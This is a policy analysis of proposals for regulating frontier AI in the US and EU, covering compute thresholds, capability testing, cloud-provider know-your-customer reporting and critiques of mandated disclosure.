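Three main federal proposals were competing for support in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when the government would learn about a model and how it could respond.

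The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Department could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive these reports. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

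Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would learn about every covered model before the public could use it. But licensing at release can come too late to address theft or a developer's internal use of a model, so reports on planned training would still be useful.

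The SAFE AI Act comes closest to treating compute as something the government might limit. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced plans for compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency. The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre require companies to specify and stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious of these inputs, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without regular reports. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

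*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A company whose AI systems run most of its experiments might improve its models much faster without increasing the size of any training run, and a report on training compute alone would not show this.

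Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The company has already published a snapshot of its own figures. A federal duty to report these measures would let officials compare companies, provided that they all counted AI's share of the work in the same way. That will be harder to standardise than FLOP. If an AI agent writes the code for an experiment and a researcher chooses which experiment to run, two companies could reasonably report different percentages for the same work.

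### Whether compute still tracks capability

Critics object that a compute threshold increasingly picks out the wrong models. Their best evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and several used considerably less compute than the threshold.

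These models fall below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, so Anthropic could release one of the most capable models in the world without having to report it to California under SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

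The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's models. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Anthropic's figure includes the training after pre-training, which rules out one easy explanation. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models but misses the strong models just below them.

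Better algorithms explain much of the change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models from different years on one scale of capability, even where they had been tested on different benchmarks. It estimated that developers needed about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months, which would avoid the EU's presumption too.

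Developers can improve a model after pre-training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and a bigger run reliably gave a better model. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch warns that regulatory frameworks often don't count the compute used for this work.

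Claude's history illustrates the effect of later training. A model's pre-training loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Differences in how Anthropic tested the models make small gaps unreliable, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

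Progress across the industry sped up at about the time training with reinforcement learning spread. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on an index combining many tests began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The timing suggests a link, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger budgets.

Some of this evidence is an objection only to laws that count pre-training compute alone. The EU's method also counts compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so it would include much of the extra training behind a model such as o3. It handles distillation less well, as the 8-billion-parameter example showed. No measure of training compute can include the compute a model uses when it thinks longer about each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several ways to increase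 capability without more training compute, and still finds thresholds useful because they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

Compute also remains a useful indicator of capability among models of the same age. A developer that trains two models with the same methods will normally get the better one from the larger run, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The relationship is weaker across developers, since one may have better methods. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it needs half as much compute for the same result, then under a single threshold it could match a competitor's model trained with twice the threshold amount before any duty applied to it.

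Kaplan's disclosure also supports compulsory reporting. Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so legislators who chose 10²⁶ were relying on guesses about how much compute the most capable models used. A government that received the true figures each quarter could have noticed the problem earlier. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but a confidential report would have avoided most of it.

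### Lower and moving thresholds

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, as 凤凰网 reports. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Companies rarely ask for stricter rules on themselves, though Anthropic might also benefit if the rule burdened smaller competitors.

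David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes that second point in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He warns that a bill with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which he attributes to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A training run of that size takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and each new generation of chips lowers the price. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million at the same rate. Sacks's worry is reasonable for a bill with no exemption for small companies, but a rule limited to large developers would mostly avoid the problem.

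The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

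Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given amount of compute produces more capability each year, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford that amount. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether it should identify models that could cause a particular kind of harm or the handful of models leading the field. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when fifty others can do the same, so for severe risks the case for lowering the threshold is stronger. A lower threshold would, however, give the regulator far more reports to read.

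A relative threshold would keep the number of models covered steady. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶. They forecast that this would cover about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The government would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, so the rule would depend on compulsory reporting from the start. The threshold would also rise whenever one company exceeded the previous largest run, which might release efficient developers such as Anthropic from duties they already had.

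Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. If a developer's methods were three times as efficient as an agreed reference, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ and cross the American thresholds. This would address the objection directly, but the factor of three would be hard to agree on. An efficiency gain may help with mathematics but not chemistry, and a developer would have to reveal a good deal about its methods for a regulator to check the adjustment.

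Some laws are also easier to update than others. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power. California's legislature removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's definitions. Instead, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, and legislators will have to pass another law to adopt them. Efficiency is improving sixfold a year, so a delay of one legislative session could leave the threshold badly out of date.

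### Testing capabilities directly

If compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, a law could apply to any model that passes certain tests. Regulators might test whether a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, or carry out a day's research without help. The law would then cover a capable model that took little compute to train, while exempting a weak one that took a lot.

A developer can estimate training compute before it can test a model's abilities, because testing requires at least a partly trained model. It can test copies saved during training, but an early copy may perform poorly on tasks that the finished model does well. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A team that gives a model good tools and a week of practice may find abilities that a quick test misses, and a developer hoping to stay outside a law has little reason to pay for the extra work. Developers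 can misreport compute too, but compute figures leave less room for interpretation.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after improving their ability to understand and monitor their models. Loss is a measure between compute and capability, and it reflects algorithmic improvements that a count of operations leaves out. Kaplan responded that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that a limit on loss alone could encourage developers to shift effort into reinforcement learning, with possible new safety risks. Any compute threshold that counted only pre-training would have the same problem.

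Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the lab's internal processes would take part. This would give a much fuller picture of risk than a FLOP figure, but it would take a regulator far more work. The regulator couldn't do this for every company that trains a model, so it would still need a simple way to decide where to send the evaluators.

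Compute can help with that decision and with scheduling the tests. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, for instance, called for a new assessment when a model was notably more capable, defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on the relevant tests. A law could similarly require a developer to report a planned training run and test the model at set points during it. The law could then drop or strengthen the developer's duties according to the results.

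### Basing duties on the company

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) published an argument for mainly regulating the companies that build frontier models, rather than the models themselves. A company's duties would begin when, for example, its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set level. Rules about particular models and uses would still have a smaller role.

A spending threshold suits the way large labs now work. A company might spend $5 billion a year on thousands of experiments, use AI to run most of them, and never train a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold for each model would miss this company, while a spending threshold would cover all its work, including models it keeps for internal use. Auditors already check large companies' spending, but "AI research" would need a careful definition so that a company couldn't classify its researchers'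 salaries as product development.

Revenue is a worse basis than spending for deciding which developers must report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue threshold for frontier developers. Under that draft, a lab with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could have trained the world's largest model without having to file a report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act closed this gap by applying its basic transparency and incident-reporting duties to any company that passed the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. It also counted spending on AI development when determining which companies were large.

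SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so they cover fewer companies than either test would alone. A rule that applied to companies meeting either test would cover both an efficient lab with a large research budget and a newcomer that spent most of its money on one very large run. Both companies would have to report the compute for each major training run, including those below 10²⁶ FLOP.

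Neither test would catch a small company that built a capable model cheaply by distilling a larger one. The European Commission could designate that model individually, but only after someone noticed what it could do.

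## The case for reports from cloud providers

Compute disclosure usually depends on developers to report their own training runs. A developer that wants to avoid attention may not report, and a foreign developer may be beyond the law's reach even when it trains its model on American machines. Some researchers would therefore require reports from the companies that rent out the chips. A similar rule already requires banks to check who their customers are and tell the government about suspicious payments.

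Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they already record how much computing each customer uses. Few can supply enough chips for a very large training run, so a regulator would deal mostly with big companies that have compliance departments. A provider also has less reason than a developer to hide a training run, unless it has invested in that developer. Microsoft, one of the largest providers, called in 2023 for a know-your-customer rule for advanced AI.

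### Checking the customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banking rules to compute. Their scheme would apply only to customers using about as much compute as the largest models of the day had taken to train. It would work as follows:

1. Before a customer passes the threshold, the provider collects its registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it.
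2. The provider checks these details against government registers and asks, in general terms, what the customer wants the compute for.
3. The provider keeps a running total of the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider cuts off access.
4. The provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include an unexplained source of money or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
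5. The provider keeps records of the customers it supplied and those it refused.

Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer rented 16,384 H100 chips, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of peak speed, the customer would trigger the warnings after about 13 and 20 weeks and reach the threshold after nearly 26. The provider would normally know much sooner, because customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

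Banking history suggests that such a scheme needs real penalties. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Complying with rules against financial crime cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme should cost a tiny fraction of that, because banks have to check millions of customers, while a cloud company would have to investigate only its largest ones.

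### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme that would cover American customers as well as foreign ones. Providers would check what their largest customers were doing as well as who they were. A customer would declare the purpose of a large job, and the provider would compare this with its usage data. If the two didn't match, the provider would question the customer, and it would report to the government if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A provider could also refuse to supply a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

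The researchers interviewed six cloud providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data they hold.

| Kind of data | Examples | Whether providers have it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Who is renting, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
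| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines are working on the same job |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of compute, and signs of training |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | What the model is and what it learned from |

Customers can hardly falsify the billing data, but it gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model. A customer that rents 16,384 H100s for a year gets about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. It could use all of it to train one model, well above the American thresholds, or five models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each below them. The provider needs data from the cluster or the machines to distinguish these cases.

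A large pre-training run leaves a recognisable pattern in that data. Tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways, and send little to the internet. The chips running a public chatbot, by contrast, are busier at some times of day than others, and they constantly receive questions and send answers.

Software can recognise such patterns fairly well in research settings. One set of classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached 95% accuracy at telling apart ten model designs. A cloud company would face a somewhat different task, distinguishing training from other work. Heim and colleagues also expect real conditions to be harder. In most of these studies, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, whereas customers use many kinds of software and machines.

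Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs a year, 20 of them reportable, and its software misclassified 5% of the reportable jobs and 5% of the rest, it would correctly flag 19 jobs and wrongly flag 49. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. A provider could reasonably question the customers behind all 68 jobs, but it shouldn't report them to the government based on the software alone.

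The growth of reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognise, because a model generating attempts at tasks puts much the same load on the chips as one answering the public's questions. Software that looks for the steady pattern of pre-training could miss much of this training. Heim and his co-authors anticipated this kind of problem and recommended that providers update their methods as algorithms and hardware change.

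### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed a narrower version of these ideas in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the proposal to Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers and to part of Biden's 2023 order on AI. The legal authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The rule therefore couldn't cover American customers.

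Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including one that rented a small server for a website. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that did business with them to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, according to FedScoop.

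The proposal did not specify which models it would cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition could have covered every sufficiently large model, and that the Commerce Secretary would have set the technical criteria later. So companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how often it would apply.

Many objections concerned the identity checks on ordinary customers. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effects on a wide range of businesses and users' privacy. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but predicted that the proposed measures would not work.

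Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University, took nearly the opposite view in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They called the identity checks an important step, despite their limitations, but advised the bureau not to require reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. If only American companies had to report, a foreign developer could rent chips elsewhere.

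When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require the AI reports. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Trump's 2021 order could in principle still support the identity checks.

California came closer to covering American customers with SB 1047, a safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature left that requirement out of SB 53 the following year.

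### Remote access for Chinese companies

American policy in 2026 has focused on denying compute to Chinese companies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent the top Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally buy.

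The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for remote access and punish companies that provide it without one. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress in late July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure. The bill is more about permission than disclosure, but a provider applying for a licence would presumably have to name the customer and say how much compute the customer wanted.

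A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, addresses reporting directly but would keep it voluntary. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June, and it would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill might reassure a provider that wanted to report a customer but feared breaking a promise of confidentiality, although it would not require a report from a provider that preferred to keep a lucrative customer.

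The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires companies to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

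"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The bureau also combines the totals of data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites.

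Under the rule, overseas data centres must do much of the work of a know-your-customer scheme, but the government learns customers' nationality and not what they are training. A data centre in Norway, for example, doesn't have to report that a British company is training a very large model there. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States under both Biden and Trump.

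The main federal bills on frontier AI are also a poor substitute for reports from cloud companies, because the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act place their chief duties on developers.

### Energy reports in the EU

The EU already collects reports from data centres for energy policy. Heim and colleagues note that owners and operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report figures such as energy use, data traffic, waste heat and use of renewable energy. That much power would run about 700 H100s, or fewer once other equipment is counted, so the threshold covers any site capable of training a leading model.

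These reports can help officials find the largest sites, but they don't identify the customers or the computing jobs they run. Adding the number and type of AI chips to the form would be a modest change. The AI Office would then know where in the EU a very large training run could take place. It could ask the operators of those few sites who was using them.

### Confidentiality and foreign competitors

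Companies put valuable code and data on rented machines because the provider promises not to look at them. Usage data is less sensitive, but it can still reveal that a developer has started a major training run, which is awkward when the provider is also a competitor. Google, for instance, rents chips to companies whose models compete with its own, and those companies would not want Google's AI researchers to know when their next model was coming.

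The best reply is that providers already have most of this data for billing and maintenance. A high threshold would also limit the extra scrutiny to a few large companies, and providers could confine the work to a separate compliance team. This makes Egan and Heim's basic scheme easy to defend, since it requires only identity documents and chip-hours. Monitoring how individual machines behave is more intrusive, and providers would at least have to explain it in their contracts.

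Foreign customers may worry more about the US government than about the provider. In 2022 the government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A French company might reasonably prefer a French cloud to one that reports the company's largest projects to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government if it is a US ally, and that the two governments could then agree on what to share.

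American providers could also lose business because of reporting rules, and the riskiest customers could move to places with less oversight. This objection is weaker for very large training runs than for ordinary cloud services, because few foreign providers have enough advanced chips. The United States and its allies also control the supply of those chips and could sell them only to countries with matching rules. The November rule already uses chip exports in this way to reach overseas data centres.

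Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, partly because it would encourage China to build its own. They also pointed out that a provider can see how much compute a customer is using and cut off access at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has been sold.

A developer might also spread its work over several providers so that none of them saw a total above the threshold. Bank customers similarly broke up large cash transactions to avoid reports. Dividing a training run is harder than dividing a deposit, because the chips work best with very fast connections between them. Providers could share information about large customers, but US competition law may restrict this, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance. Alternatively, each provider could report to the government at a lower threshold and let officials add up the totals. Officials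 would then receive reports on more customers, most of whom would be of no interest.

### Developers with their own data centres

A rule limited to rented chips would miss much of the industry. Google, Meta and xAI have built huge data centres of their own. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines, so no cloud company could have reported it, however low the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied more on outside suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the rule would cover a large part of their training.

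Such a rule might be most useful for finding developers that the government doesn't know about. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. A new developer is more likely to rent chips than to spend billions of dollars on a data centre before it has a product. The government already knows that Google trains large models, but it may not know about a company founded last year that has just rented 20,000 chips.

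Heim and colleagues would treat a company that uses its own chips as both provider and customer, requiring it to keep the same records and file the same reports as a cloud provider. This would bring Google and Meta into the scheme, but the government would again depend on developers to report themselves. Close partnerships between providers and developers cause a milder form of the same problem. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it profits if Anthropic's training goes quickly. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny in such cases, along with protection for whistleblowers.

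Reports from cloud providers have one advantage over a rule about individual models, because providers can see all the compute a customer rents from them. A quarterly report of each large customer's total chip-hours would include work on models below the compute thresholds, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the provider could produce it from billing records without classifying any jobs. But the total would also include the compute Anthropic uses to serve its own customers. To separate that from work on models, officials would need either the provider's usage data or a breakdown from Anthropic.

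## The case that disclosure rules achieve little

Summaries, documentation forms and compute reports matter only if somebody acts on them, and some critics doubt that many people will. Most of these critics want AI companies regulated more heavily and worry that legislators will settle for disclosure rules.

### Three gaps between a rule and its effect

Shen and colleagues, who introduced the specification gap, also describe an enforcement gap and an impact gap. The specification gap comes from the fallacy that disclosure rules require the information needed to serve their purpose, the enforcement gap from the fallacy that companies will supply it accurately, and the impact gap from the fallacy that publishing it will change what companies do.

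To show the specification gap, they worked out the least information each goal would need. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on her personal data needs a way to submit that data and get a yes or no, which no current policy requires. An auditor checking whether the data represents the public fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even the whole dataset would not be enough for some goals. Representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, and a developer can, for example, correct for a skewed dataset by giving the rarer examples more weight in training.

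California's AB 2013 shows how amendments can remove much of the information a disclosure bill needs to serve its purpose. A legislative committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data AI products were trained on. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

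The main evidence for the enforcement gap comes from US food labels, the model for the "nutrition facts" that some researchers want for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

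AB 2013 has weaker enforcement than food labelling because it assigns no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law. A novelist who sues under that law must show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is harder than showing that she lost money because it copied her book. An honest disclosure could help her win a much larger copyright claim, so a developer might reasonably decide that breaking the disclosure law risks less money than complying with it.

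Disclosure rules can fail to help people even when every disclosure is accurate. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, some food companies added sesame to their products and listed it because that was easier than keeping traces out. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer foods they could eat. An AI developer could similarly state that its data may contain personal information and keep collecting it. Customers who object may have no alternative, since developers train most large models on much the same web pages.

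The three gaps don't apply equally to every rule. The EU has a standard template, a regulator and large fines, so the enforcement gap is mainly a Californian problem. The lack of alternatives matters to a consumer choosing a chatbot but not to a newspaper deciding whether to sue. Shen and her co-authors are most persuasive about rules that rely on ordinary customers.

### What a list of contents leaves out

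Will Orr, a researcher who studies how people build datasets, thinks even a much more detailed summary would reveal little about why the developer included the data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that outsiders who don't know those reasons have little to contest.

Web crawlers are his best example. Developers may name their crawlers, but outsiders don't know how they find new pages or which ones they collect first. These choices can fill a dataset with older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A list of the websites in the dataset would show the imbalance, but not whether the developer chose it, missed it or tried to correct it.

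Orr also distrusts documentation written afterwards. He and Kate Crawford interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) and found the work messy. Documentation tends to make improvised decisions look like a tidy sequence, which hides where somebody could have chosen differently.

This is a good argument for asking developers to give reasons. Datasheets and Annex XI of the EU's AI Act already ask for them, though only regulators can see the Annex XI answers. But reasons can be as vague as lists, and a description of a developer's crawling strategy is of little use to an illustrator who wants to know whether the developer copied her pictures.

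Orr calls the early filings "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar charge in its title, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Critics fear that a company can use a vague filing as proof of its openness, and that legislators who have passed a disclosure law will consider the problem solved. The filings alone can't establish either effect, but complacency among legislators is a real risk wherever disclosure was a compromise.

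### The wider dispute over mandated disclosure

Legal scholars were debating mandatory disclosure long before AI. Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that such laws fail because legislators find them politically easy to enact, companies have little incentive to disclose well, and the people who receive the information can't use it. Home loans in the United States, for example, come with some fifty disclosure forms. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

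*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that this verdict is too sweeping because the two scholars ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) reached a more moderate conclusion in *Full Disclosure*, which examined eighteen policies. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant, but thought that good design could make a difference.

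*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) restates their explanation, an "action cycle". People must notice the information, understand it and let it affect a choice. The company must then notice their response and improve what the law was meant to improve. If any step fails, the policy fails. Journalists or campaigners can help by simplifying complicated data, for example into a ranking.

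Weil and colleagues would use a tool other than disclosure when there is no agreed measure, when officials can't explain the risk clearly, or when no agency has the capacity to run the disclosure system. California's training-data law arguably meets all three conditions. The first is less of a problem for reports of training compute, because FLOP is an agreed unit even if people dispute how it relates to risk.

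### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The most famous success in the literature on disclosure is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and by January the county was issuing hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows.

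Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined three years of inspections with tax records for 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions. Restaurants received their first cards at different times, and cities within the county made display compulsory on different dates, so they could compare restaurants with and without cards in the same period. They found that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Revenue had been unrelated to hygiene before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

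Later research undermined the hospital figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the original hospital data began in 1995. Admissions were already falling from that peak when the grades were introduced. The original method also produced the same "effect" when applied to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

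In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that the benefits of grading may have spread to nearby counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that admissions fell just as fast across a region of 55,000 square miles, whereas a spillover should have appeared in Los Angeles first. They trace the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch, which is a more convincing explanation. Daniel Ho also co-wrote the paper on the three gaps.

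The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since nobody in this exchange re-examined them. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out more generous grading by inspectors. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. Without the hospital result, it is harder to say how much of that rise came from cleaner kitchens.

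Later evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that Salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced restaurant grades. Other changes in the city could have contributed.

A summary of training data has none of the advantages that helped diners use restaurant grades. Diners saw a single letter when they were choosing where to eat, there was usually another restaurant nearby, and a public inspector had awarded the grade.

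### The Toxics Release Inventory

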